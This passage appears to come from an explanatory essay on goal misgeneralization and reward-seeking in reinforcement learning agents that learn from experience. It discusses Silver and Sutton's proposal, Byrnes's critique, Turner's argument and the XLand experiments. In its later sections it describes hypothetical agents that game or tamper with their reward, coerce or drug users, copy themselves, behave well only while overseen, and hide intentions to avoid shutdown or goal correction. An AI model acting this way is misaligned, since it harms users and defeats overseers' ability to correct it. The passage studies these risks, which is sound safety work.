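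Cycling keeps its old value of 0.26, so the agent never recommends it, even though it would now earn the most reward. Feedback has lowered the value of the plan that the agent overrated, but cycling is still underrated. Occasional random recommendations would eventually reveal the mistake. The maze agents trained on two goals in a row also kept early values that no later reward contradicted.

Planning might solve this problem. Silver and Sutton suggest that the agent could use a world model to predict how a recommendation, such as a local gym or a health podcast, would change the user's heart rate or sleep. If the agent passed those predictions through the current reward network, it would switch to cycling as soon as the weights changed. But a world model that had learned to predict reward directly, like MuZero's, would keep predicting the old reward until new experience corrected it. Silver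 and Sutton say the model should predict reward but don't specify how it would keep up with a changing reward function.

### Networks that stop learning

Gradual correction also requires a network that can still change after years of training. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that standard deep-learning methods gradually lose this ability, called plasticity, when they have to keep learning, until they learn no better than a shallow network. The simulated four-legged robot that never recovered from excessive early training is a related case.

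In a 2026 Sequoia interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton explains that ordinary training starts with random weights and uses up the variety they provide. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding new units with random weights while the rest of the network trains as usual. Training keeps the new units that prove useful.

The opposite problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the network has already learned. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, says in the interview that updating a whole model on one new example damages its earlier knowledge. Companies that update a deployed model avoid this by pooling data from many users, but an agent with a single user has only one stream of data. Sutton proposes giving every weight its own step size, which sets how far an update can move that weight, and learning the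 step sizes as well. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that need to change.

If the health agent lost plasticity, its values would barely change, even if the user complained about long walks and the reward network responded correctly. Forgetting could remove a good value. For example, an agent that had learned not to wake the user at night might lose that lesson during a year in which the situation never arose.

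Tiny step sizes would protect a useful lesson, but they could also protect a proxy goal stored in the same weights. An algorithm that preserves old knowledge has no obvious way to distinguish a useful restraint from a mistaken value that has not yet caused trouble. Nobody appears to have measured how continual backpropagation or separate step sizes affect an agent's learned goals.

Experimenters would also need a different kind of test, because a lifelong agent has no separate test phase like the one in the CoinRun experiments. The useful measurement would be how much damage the agent does before it corrects itself, as in the world where the tree-chopping agent first felled almost all the trees. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that four standard foundations of reinforcement learning work against continual learning. It replaces the usual mathematical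 formalism with one based on the agent's history, and the usual measure of success with deviation regret.

### Which goal the agent would acquire

In the fitness example, the user's health, tracker readings and reported satisfaction would mostly rise and fall together. An agent that can only send recommendations would behave almost the same whichever of the three it pursued. The differences would appear when it gained new abilities or met unusual circumstances.

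In his critique of the proposal, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes gives the example of an agent that takes the user's tracker and attaches it to a paint shaker. This would be specification gaming because the reward rises with the step count, and further learning would strengthen the behaviour unless someone corrected the reward function. If the agent instead came to value gym visits for their own sake and kept sending an injured user there, its reward would fall, and further learning would usually correct the mistake.

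The delay between an action and its measured effect would probably influence which signal the agent came to value. A walk raises the step count the same day, whereas resting heart rate might take a month to improve. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, a reward 30 days away counts for only about 4% of its full amount. At 0.999 it counts for 97%, but the agent then has to work out which of a month's recommendations caused the improvement. The image classifiers that relied on easy features over more accurate ones suggest that quick, frequent signals would dominate the agent's early values, but nobody has tested this extrapolation on agents that learn from delayed signals in the real world.

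The reward network could learn a proxy too. Byrnes imagines a version that combines 100 measurements, so it has 100 weights to set. A user who reports satisfaction every two weeks gives it 26 numbers a year. Even if satisfaction depended linearly on the weights, a year of reports would leave them free to vary in at least 74 independent directions. The reward function would be poorly determined because a little human data would guide a great deal of autonomous learning, which Silver and Sutton count as an advantage.

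Reports from many users and sensible starting weights would help the network learn what users care about, but they would not separate signals that moved together for everyone. If users were happiest in weeks when they both walked more and saw their friends, the network might reward the walking when they cared about the company. An agent could then pursue exactly what its reward function specified, but the reward function would have learned the wrong goal from correct feedback, much as the CoinRun agent learned to reach the end of the level because the coin was always there in training.

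### Silver and Sutton's safety case

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their agents would bring new risks. An agent that works by itself for long periods gives people fewer chances to intervene. Moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may also make an agent harder to interpret. They call for more research but also claim three safety benefits.

An agent that keeps learning could adapt to changes such as broken hardware or a pandemic, whereas a system with fixed weights might keep doing something that no longer made sense. The learning agent could also notice that its behaviour was causing concern or distress and change course.

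The second is gradual correction of the reward function. In an old thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources to make more of them. Silver and Sutton expect that signs of human concern would change the reward long before this happened. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system. They add that, as with human goals, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

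Their third benefit is that agents that depend on physical experience might improve themselves more slowly. Even a drug designed by an AI, for example, still needs trials that take time.

Correction by feedback works best for mistakes that people notice early and can undo, such as the tiring walks. Hannah Fry raised a harder case with Silver on DeepMind's podcast in April 2025, pointing out that an agent told to minimize a person's resting heart rate would do best at zero. Silver answered that the agent should change its combination of measurements in response to human feedback, but added that he did not claim to have the answers. A user who has died can't give that feedback, and even in less extreme cases it arrives only after the agent has acted, when the effects may be irreversible.

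An agent's ability to notice people's distress protects them only if their distress also lowers the agent's reward or the value of its plans. Slow experiments limit agents in medicine, but much less in programming or mathematics, where an agent can check its work by computer. The science agent in Silver and Sutton's example would develop and run simulations.

Relying on grounded rewards also removes a safeguard. An expert who judges plans in advance can reject harmful ones, even if they sometimes reject brilliant ones too. Byrnes points to Silver's colleagues at DeepMind who developed the training method MONA. They also discuss effective strategies that people do not understand, but they want to prevent them. MONA limits an agent to short-term rewards, which makes such strategies less likely but sacrifices the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes finds MONA too limiting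 and agrees with Silver and Sutton that general intelligence probably requires long-term goals.

### Can a user adjust the reward to a safe one?

Byrnes mainly objects that an agent could game every reward function in the adjustable family. It could raise the fitness reward by threatening to kill the user unless they exercised, or by drugging them to increase recorded sleep. An agent helping someone learn Spanish over five years might copy itself and steal money in case it proved useful, or bribe whoever administered the exam.

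Byrnes considers the two-level design separately. As he reads it, a small learning system inside the reward function chooses the 100 weights, and the user trains that system with two buttons, one for good and one for bad. Byrnes calls the set of possible choices "a 100-dimensional snake pit", because every option is dangerous, however sophisticated the method for choosing among them. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that the user's feedback could instead count as the single overall reward. Byrnes replies that the agent could then coerce or manipulate the user.

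When an agent games its reward, engineers can switch it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and to produce profitable products, but to fail once an agent can foresee that its programmers might switch it off and plan around them. Earlier warning signs might not help much, because engineers would train the visible misbehaviour away and conclude that they had solved the problem. If he is right, years of good behaviour from weaker agents would be weak evidence of how a much stronger one would behave.

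Byrnes's objection is convincing against the idea that adjustment alone makes an agent safe. It is less conclusive about every possible combination of signals, because he supports it with examples and a challenge to propose a reward he cannot game. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, but expects it to look very different from these measurements. His examples also assume an agent that is capable enough to coerce people and whose plans closely track its reward.

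Sutton and Byrnes exchanged replies on X in April 2025. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asks whether fear of future AIs reflects something about the AIs or about people's attitude to "the other", and points out that these AIs "don't even exist yet". Byrnes answers that people can reason about future agents from their algorithms, as Sutton does in his essay with Silver. This is a fair reply, since the essay's claims about gradual correction and noticing distress are also predictions about agents that nobody has built.

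### Values learned while the agent is weak

A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that an agent would not learn to value coercion, because while its values were forming it would be too weak to force people to give good feedback, and any attempt would bring bad feedback. The commenter thought it more likely that the agent would learn to value a complicated proxy that predicted reward well in familiar situations but led to strange results in unfamiliar ones.

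Byrnes disagreed that early lessons would last, because a capable agent that explores widely can discover that something that once failed now works. He agreed with the commenter that self-modification was an exception, since an agent could use it to protect its values from later rewards.

The disagreement depends partly on how the agent judges plans. Suppose it once pressured a user and received bad feedback. If it judges plans by past results, it may avoid pressure even after becoming strong enough to succeed, like the agent that never tried the drug. If it predicts each plan's consequences and scores them with the reward network, it can work out that pressure would now succeed without trying it again, because its world model can predict that a frightened user will press the "good" button. With an accurate world model, the early failure would therefore no longer deter the agent. No experiment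 on from-scratch agents appears to have tested this, though a test would need only a simple simulated overseer whom the agent could influence late in training but not early.

The commenter also expected AIs to take on problems so hard that nobody could judge whether their solutions were good. Byrnes agreed that no reward function based on judging an AI's behaviour could stay reliable all the way to superintelligence. Two-level adjustment has the same limit, because its top level consists of human judgements. For example, a user can tell that they are tired but may not know whether an agent's five-year plan serves their interests.

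Another commenter wondered whether companies would have to solve reward gaming anyway, because an agent that cheats on its tasks is less useful. Byrnes expected developers to fix flagrant cheating with ordinary feedback. A further reply agreed for the cases developers test, but predicted failures in more extreme, untested cases. The boundary between tested and untested cases keeps moving as a lifelong agent's abilities grow.

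### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each founded a company to build agents that learn from experience. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company was registered in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. In April 2026, the company announced that it had raised $1.1 billion. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)*, a Dutch news report, put its valuation at $5.1 billion and listed Nvidia, Google and a British state fund for AI among the investors.

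The company then arranged to use Google Cloud and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it had named six more "cofounders", whom Kahn describes as veterans of DeepMind, the AI company InstaDeep and the venture firm Flying Fish.

Ineffable's plan is stricter than the 2025 essay, which allowed for human data. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia, one of the company's investors, describes a "superlearner" that would acquire all its knowledge through its own experience, without pretraining or imitation. The agent would learn entirely from scratch in "a world built to teach it", which suggests that the company would design the environment.

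Sutton and Javed's company, Oak Lab, began in 2026. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that they left Keen Technologies, a startup founded by the programmer John Carmack, to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. They hope to run a trillion adjustable weights on that much power. Javed calls this impossible with current technology but thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years. Sutton described current deep-learning methods as "weak and inefficient" in a statement quoted by BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*.

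Sutton and Javed are sceptical of training agents in worlds that people build. They argue that the real world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, partly because it contains other agents. A human-made simulator improves only when its engineers notice an error, whereas an agent that learns its own world model can correct it from experience. They accept that the learned model will be a rough approximation, suited to the part of the world the agent currently occupies.

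Whether an agent learns in a constructed world or the real one affects its goals as well as its skills. In a constructed world, designers can add levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, and a disaster hurts nobody, but a proxy that works everywhere in that world will survive training. An agent in the real world will eventually meet situations that no designer thought of, where its actions have real consequences. If its knowledge only ever approximates its current surroundings, each move somewhere new will test whether its values still fit.

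*The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, describes the design that Oak Lab is named after, an agent in which every part learns continually. The agent would construct new features of its situation, set itself subtasks based on them, and learn to solve each one. It would also learn a model of what each solution leads to and use that model in planning. For example, a robot might discover that "holding a key" is a useful feature and practise getting keys before it needs one.

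This builds skills efficiently, but it gives the agent many targets that no designer chose. The agent trained on keys and chests, for example, came to pursue keys for their own sake, though they were only a means to reward. In Sutton's design, the agent would also track how useful each feature and subtask was and discard those that stopped helping. No one has tested whether this would remove a target like surplus keys before it did harm, and Sutton regards parts of the design as unfinished because they depend on reliable continual learning.

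Neither company appears to have published a reward function for its agents, a method for checking what goals they acquire, or an explanation of how it would control a capable one. In the interview with Sequoia, Sutton and Javed discuss forgetting, abstraction and energy use at length, but not what the agent should be rewarded for.

Sutton does not expect every future robot to learn from scratch, because engineers could copy a trained one and let each copy keep learning. The copies would acquire different knowledge as their experiences diverged, but all would start with the original robot's values. A proxy goal that survived the original's training would therefore be present in every copy, and each would have to unlearn it separately.

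## Whether findings from small agents hold for more capable ones

If two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, the reward cannot determine which one the agent learns, however capable the agent is. But capability and varied training can change which goals earn the same reward.

Suppose engineers build a far more capable maze robot. A sensor on the charger sends a signal when the robot docks, and the reward function returns 1 when the signal arrives. The robot could come to pursue the charger, as intended, or a proxy such as the corner where the charger usually stood. It could also come to pursue the reward itself by any means that works, which is called reward-seeking. A reward-seeking robot would go to the charger as long as that was the best way to trigger the signal, but it might short the sensor's wire if it learned how.

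| Situation | Robot that seeks the charger | Robot that seeks the corner | Robot that seeks reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charger in the corner | Charger, reward 1 | Corner, reward 1 | Charger, reward 1 |
| Charger elsewhere | Charger, reward 1 | Corner, reward 0 | Charger, reward 1 |
| Charger elsewhere, wire close to the robot | Charger, reward 1 | Corner, reward 0 | Wire, reward 1 but sooner |

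More varied training makes an agent more likely to learn the intended goal instead of learning to go to the corner, because it adds situations in which going to the corner earns no reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) attributes goal misgeneralization to training on a limited amount of data. Greater capability could also help, since a robot that recognizes chargers anywhere can learn more from the few levels where the charger has moved.

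Better planning can also help an agent pursue the proxy instead of the intended goal, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns. A robot that understood its training might go to the charger whenever engineers were watching, so that they would not train away its attraction to corners. Moving the charger would then not reduce its reward.

Moving the charger does not count against reward-seeking either, because no training situation can lower the reward of a robot that seeks reward successfully. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. That description fits a robot that first discovers after training that it can get reward by shorting an exposed wire. If the robot had already earned reward this way during training, its behavior would be closer to specification gaming.

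### Agents that receive their goal as an input

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents from scratch on far more varied tasks in XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. They built each goal from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow one. The agent receives a first-person view of the world and a coded description of its goal. It earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the goal is satisfied, but it never observes this reward. The goal differs between episodes, so an agent that always headed for the same kind of object would often earn nothing.

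The team trained five generations of agents on about 700,000 different games. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, which is a lenient measure because a single rewarded step out of 900 was enough to count. The team found that the remaining tasks were impossible even for a human. Some of them required the agent to make an opponent hold an object. On tasks that the team designed by hand, the agent averaged a score of 585 out of 900.

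The experimenters also changed the goal in the middle of an episode, which had never happened in training. In 500 tasks with simple goals, the agent did almost exactly as well after the change as when they reset its memory at that moment. This is good evidence that the description controls what the agent pursues, at least when the goal is simple. The description is in effect an objective that can be swapped. Nobody has isolated one in the Sokoban network, but here the designers supplied it as an input.

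The XLand agent seems to have lost at least one early habit, that of undoing a goal it had satisfied. To encourage exploration, the first two generations earned reward for satisfying a goal and then for undoing it. Later generations earned the ordinary reward, and each began by learning from the best agent of the previous generation. In a test with three cubes, the final agent shuffled the cubes until they satisfied the goal, then left them alone. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that early values persisted in their maze agents, but those values usually didn't reduce later reward. Undoing a satisfied goal would have reduced the XLand agent's reward in every later generation. Each generation also started with a new network, which may have helped remove the habit.

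The agent also kept other habits from training. Every training world let it get out of any place it could reach, and in a test world with a chasm, it fell in and was trapped. Stooke and colleagues suggest that it assumed it could not get stuck. This looks more like a mistaken belief than a wrong goal, since the agent was trying to reach the right object. In another game, the agent could use either of two equally distant spheres, one of which the other player might also want. It increasingly chose the sphere that avoided a conflict as training went on, although on average this did not necessarily raise its return in that game. This preference is harmless, but it came from training on other tasks, and a proxy could arise in the same way.

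In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules to XLand about what happens when certain objects meet, and often hid some of them from the agent. Their agent, AdA, had up to six attempts at each training task and kept its memory between attempts. It therefore learned to experiment during a task, and could still do so once its weights were fixed. With more attempts, it improved on over 80% of unseen test tasks, and on 30 hand-designed tasks it adapted about as quickly as human players.

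"Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" compared training an agent, AdA, on 200 million tasks with training it on 25 billion. The larger pool led to better scores on unseen tasks, and the difference was greater for the larger of two networks. The paper concludes that large networks may be especially prone to overfitting a small pool. If so, a bigger network trained on the same tasks could generalize less well than its size suggests. Selecting AdA's training tasks by estimated regret also worked much better than choosing them at random. These scores do not separate skill from goals, so they cannot show whether the extra variety removed proxy goals.

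The XLand results make a single fixed proxy very unlikely, because no one object or place would satisfy so many different goals. They provide little evidence about proxies that the task generator never separated from the goal. Researchers could test for one by, for example, always placing the target object on a high floor during training and then moving it to a low one, but neither team reports such a test. Every possible goal in XLand also had an exact reward, whereas a general agent asked to improve someone's fitness would have only measurements that it might be able to game.

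Unlike the first XLand agent, AdA also receives its previous reward as an input. An agent that uses reward to improve in billions of different tasks might come to pursue reward itself. Bauer and colleagues did not report what AdA does when the reward contradicts the goal description. But the sphere-visiting agent that followed a wrong partner could also observe its past rewards, so observing reward is not enough to make an agent pursue it.

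### Turner's case against reward as the goal

Alex Turner, who helped develop shard theory, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward is unlikely to become an agent's main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

In his example, a person presses a button to reward an agent whenever it puts trash in a can. The agent's network is processing information about trash at those moments, so the reward strengthens the computations the agent uses to recognize trash and carry it to the can. If the agent later learns that pressing the button updates its network, it still has no reason to press it, because training has never strengthened decisions made for the sake of reward. If it already values a clean room, it may even avoid the button, since pressing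 it would train the agent to care about buttons instead of trash.

Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most human desires are for other things. This doesn't make reward-seeking unlikely, however. Training could produce either kind of agent when both score equally well, and a single training situation in which the agent could tamper with its reward signal would favour the one that seeks reward.

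Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually find the policy with the highest return. Turner thinks they are irrelevant to general agents in the real world, because they require far more exploration than such an agent could survive. For example, an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. An agent could also get its first reward from a button that gives reward by pressing it accidentally while exploring, so Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

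He concedes that he expects intelligent agents to have some weaker desires for reward, as many people do, and that he had not analysed how pretraining on text would change the argument. According to a 2023 note, the essay covers model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which train a policy without a world model. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the online writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

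Whether an agent might press the button without ever having tried it depends on its algorithm, as with the addictive drug. A MuZero agent that correctly predicted the reward could do so, but an agent of the kind Byrnes describes might not. Turner's argument is therefore strongest for an agent with only a policy and weakest for one that searches with an accurate model of reward.

### Toy scaling laws for reward-seeking

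Turner also concedes that a broad curriculum could strengthen reward-seeking. Solving mazes and writing sonnets require different skills, but a habit of working out what will earn reward could help with both. *Physics of RL* (2026), a post about training in general that draws on work with language models, models this idea mathematically. It loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that, across many environments, habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts on that reasoning.

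The model divides an agent's attempts at a task into two kinds. With probability p the agent reasons about reward, and its expected reward is then S, the reward-seeking skill. Otherwise it relies on methods specific to the task, and its expected reward is L, the local skill. The overall expected reward is

R = pS + (1 − p)L

Training changes p, S and L in whatever direction raises R. Each can approach 0 or 1 but never pass it, so the model tracks their log odds. Leaving out constants, the log odds change at these rates:

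- **Habit of reward-seeking:** p(1 − p)(S − L)
- **Reward-seeking skill:** pS(1 − S)
- **Local skill:** (1 − p)L(1 − L)

Reward-seeking becomes more common only while S is greater than L. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the agent uses it. Each rate also has a multiplier, called its learnability, which sets how easily training changes it.

As an invented example, suppose that p is 0.01, S is 0.6, L is 0.3, and all learnabilities are 1. Reward-seeking works twice as well as the local methods, but the agent rarely tries it. The log odds of reward-seeking rise at about 0.003, while those of the local skill rise at about 0.208, about 70 times as fast. The local methods catch up before reward-seeking becomes noticeably more common.

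Training on many environments can reverse this. If the habit of reward-seeking transfers fully between them, a hundred similar environments strengthen it a hundred times as fast. If neither skill transfers, each still improves at its old rate. In this illustration, reward-seeking prevails once there are about 120 environments. With a starting probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the threshold rises to about 1,200. *Physics of RL* calls this threshold the critical diversity, and finds that plotting it against the starting probability on logarithmic axes gives a roughly straight line.

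Diversity favours reward-seeking only under some assumptions. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts with an advantage and the local skill does not improve too quickly, or if it starts without one but improves much faster. Adding environments helps it when its skill transfers especially well, or when it already has one of those advantages. In simulations where the environments differed from one another, the critical diversity followed the same trend. These simulations used up to 10,000 environments, but getting usable results required rescaling the distances between them, so only the trend is meaningful.

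No experiment has yet tested the model. One of its assumptions, which the author calls unrealistic, is that getting better at a task by local methods never makes reward-seeking more effective. The proposed test would first train language models to reason about reward, then check whether the habit grows and transfers as predicted. The author and colleagues have seen reward-seeking reasoning emerge in language models without deliberately training it, which shows that the phenomenon exists but does not confirm the proposed law.

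A commenter on the post noted that arithmetic probably also transfers well between tasks, though it isn't a form of reward-seeking. The same is true of reading a goal description and carrying it out. Doing so was useful to the first XLand agent in every task, and that agent could not see its reward. The argument from diversity may therefore support goal-following wherever the designer can state the goal as an input. It supports reward-seeking more strongly when the tasks have no usable description and the agent has to infer what each one rewards.

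The post also distinguishes reward-seeking from harmful behaviour. An agent that thinks about reward may still behave well. A low probability of reward-seeking would not rule out specification gaming, because an agent might threaten a user to raise their step count without ever thinking about reward.

### Learning without human text

A language model is pretrained on text about coins, chargers and human wishes, so reinforcement learning can attach value to concepts the model already has. An agent trained from scratch may never form a separate concept of the coin, and a designer cannot strengthen the concept of "what the user wants" in a network that lacks it.

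The agent also starts earning reward long before it understands the world, so its first values must attach to features that are easy to learn, such as a colour or a direction. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the strategies a model explores first can determine the solution it ends up learning. Geodesic studies how a language model's earlier training prepares it for reinforcement learning. An agent trained from scratch has no earlier training, so its random initial weights and first lucky rewards would have to influence which strategies it explores first.

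Experiments with AdA provide some evidence that early learning can do lasting damage, though to skills rather than goals. A large AdA network trained from scratch did worse than one about a tenth of its size. When the large network also learned from a smaller trained agent for its first 4 billion steps, it clearly outperformed the small network. Even a student the same size as its teacher did much better than the teacher for the same total amount of experience. Bauer and colleagues suspect that networks form bad representations early and that a teacher helps them avoid this. If goals behave similarly, a fresh network taught by an older agent might avoid some of that agent's early mistakes, but it would also learn from that agent's choices.

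Training without human text also has advantages. A new from-scratch agent doesn't know that it has designers or a training process, so it cannot reason about how to please or deceive them. Its starting probability of reward-seeking should be close to zero. In *Physics of RL*, the lower this probability is, the more diversity is needed before reward-seeking takes over. Existing from-scratch agents are safe in this respect because nothing in their games could teach them about people, but an agent that learned for years in the real world would eventually find out about them.

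The agent would then learn about its training after its first values had formed. Turner's argument depends on this order, since an agent that already values a clean room has a reason to leave the reward button alone. The same order could protect a wrong goal, because an agent that already values the corner has a reason to stop engineers from changing that goal. Without prior knowledge of its training, an agent is less likely to pursue the reward signal, at least at first, but this doesn't ensure that it forms the intended goal instead.

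Mistakes are also harder to notice with an agent trained from scratch, because it doesn't write its reasoning in a human language. Researchers have identified reward-seeking in language models from their reasoning, but with a from-scratch agent they would have to rely on its behaviour or on methods like those used on the Sokoban network.

### Whether early failures give enough warning

Developers already correct wrong goals by changing the reward function or training environment and trying again, which Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop" in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. For the boat that circled in the lagoon, they could add rewards for passing waypoints on the course.

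Byrnes expects this loop to fail rather sharply once an agent can plan around it. An agent that expects its programmers to switch it off will plan for that, using the same ordinary planning as a person who packs a lunch because they suspect the cafeteria will be closed. The agent might hide its intentions while it gathers resources and copies itself to other computers.

Repeatedly rejecting and retraining agents that visibly misbehave can still leave some with hidden wrong goals, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that of 1,000 trained agents, 900 misbehave visibly, 90 have the intended goal, and 10 have a wrong goal but behave well as long as someone could correct them. Developers reject the 900, and 10% of the remaining agents have a hidden wrong goal. If they keep retraining the rejected agents and the proportions are the same each time, they eventually have about 900 agents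 with the intended goal and 100 with a hidden wrong one, which is still 10%. If no agent were capable of hiding, the same process would leave only agents that behaved as intended in the tested situations.

There is a serious case for trusting the loop longer than Byrnes does. Failures in small agents, such as the one in CoinRun, do little harm and are easy to see. Researchers can now predict most of a maze agent's preferences between pairs of objects from its other choices, and estimate how rare distinguishing levels must be before ordinary training fails. Developers who understood why failures occur could prevent them in stronger agents instead of waiting for them to appear and then training them away. Brown and Young present their work as a foundation for this kind of prediction, though they deliberately chose a simple setting.

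This reply holds only if the causes of failure stay the same as agents become more capable. The basic cause does, because reward can't distinguish between two goals that always earn the same amount, however capable the agent is. The details are less likely to carry over. One group of small maze agents followed colour and another followed shape, so a ranking of features measured in mazes probably won't predict what an agent with a world model of human society comes to value. The reply also holds only if the important failures appear in agents too weak to hide them. None of the small agents could deceive its developers, so their failures can't show how an agent capable of deception would behave.

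Byrnes's argument holds only if a wrong goal survives each round of correction until the agent understands its developers, and if the agent becomes good at hiding before its early attempts expose it. A from-scratch agent would have to learn about people from experience, so its first attempts at deception might be clumsy, and developers could then stop and study it. Byrnes expects them to penalize the attempts they catch, which would teach the agent to hide better. Developers could avoid this by changing the design when they catch an attempt, but they would have to give up a system that was otherwise working and perhaps profitable.

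Some failures would do damage even if the agent hid nothing. Shah and colleagues could see their tree-chopping agent clear the trees from most of its worlds, but they could also start another run. Visible signs of failure in a more capable agent are useful only if they appear while people can still stop the agent and undo what it has done.
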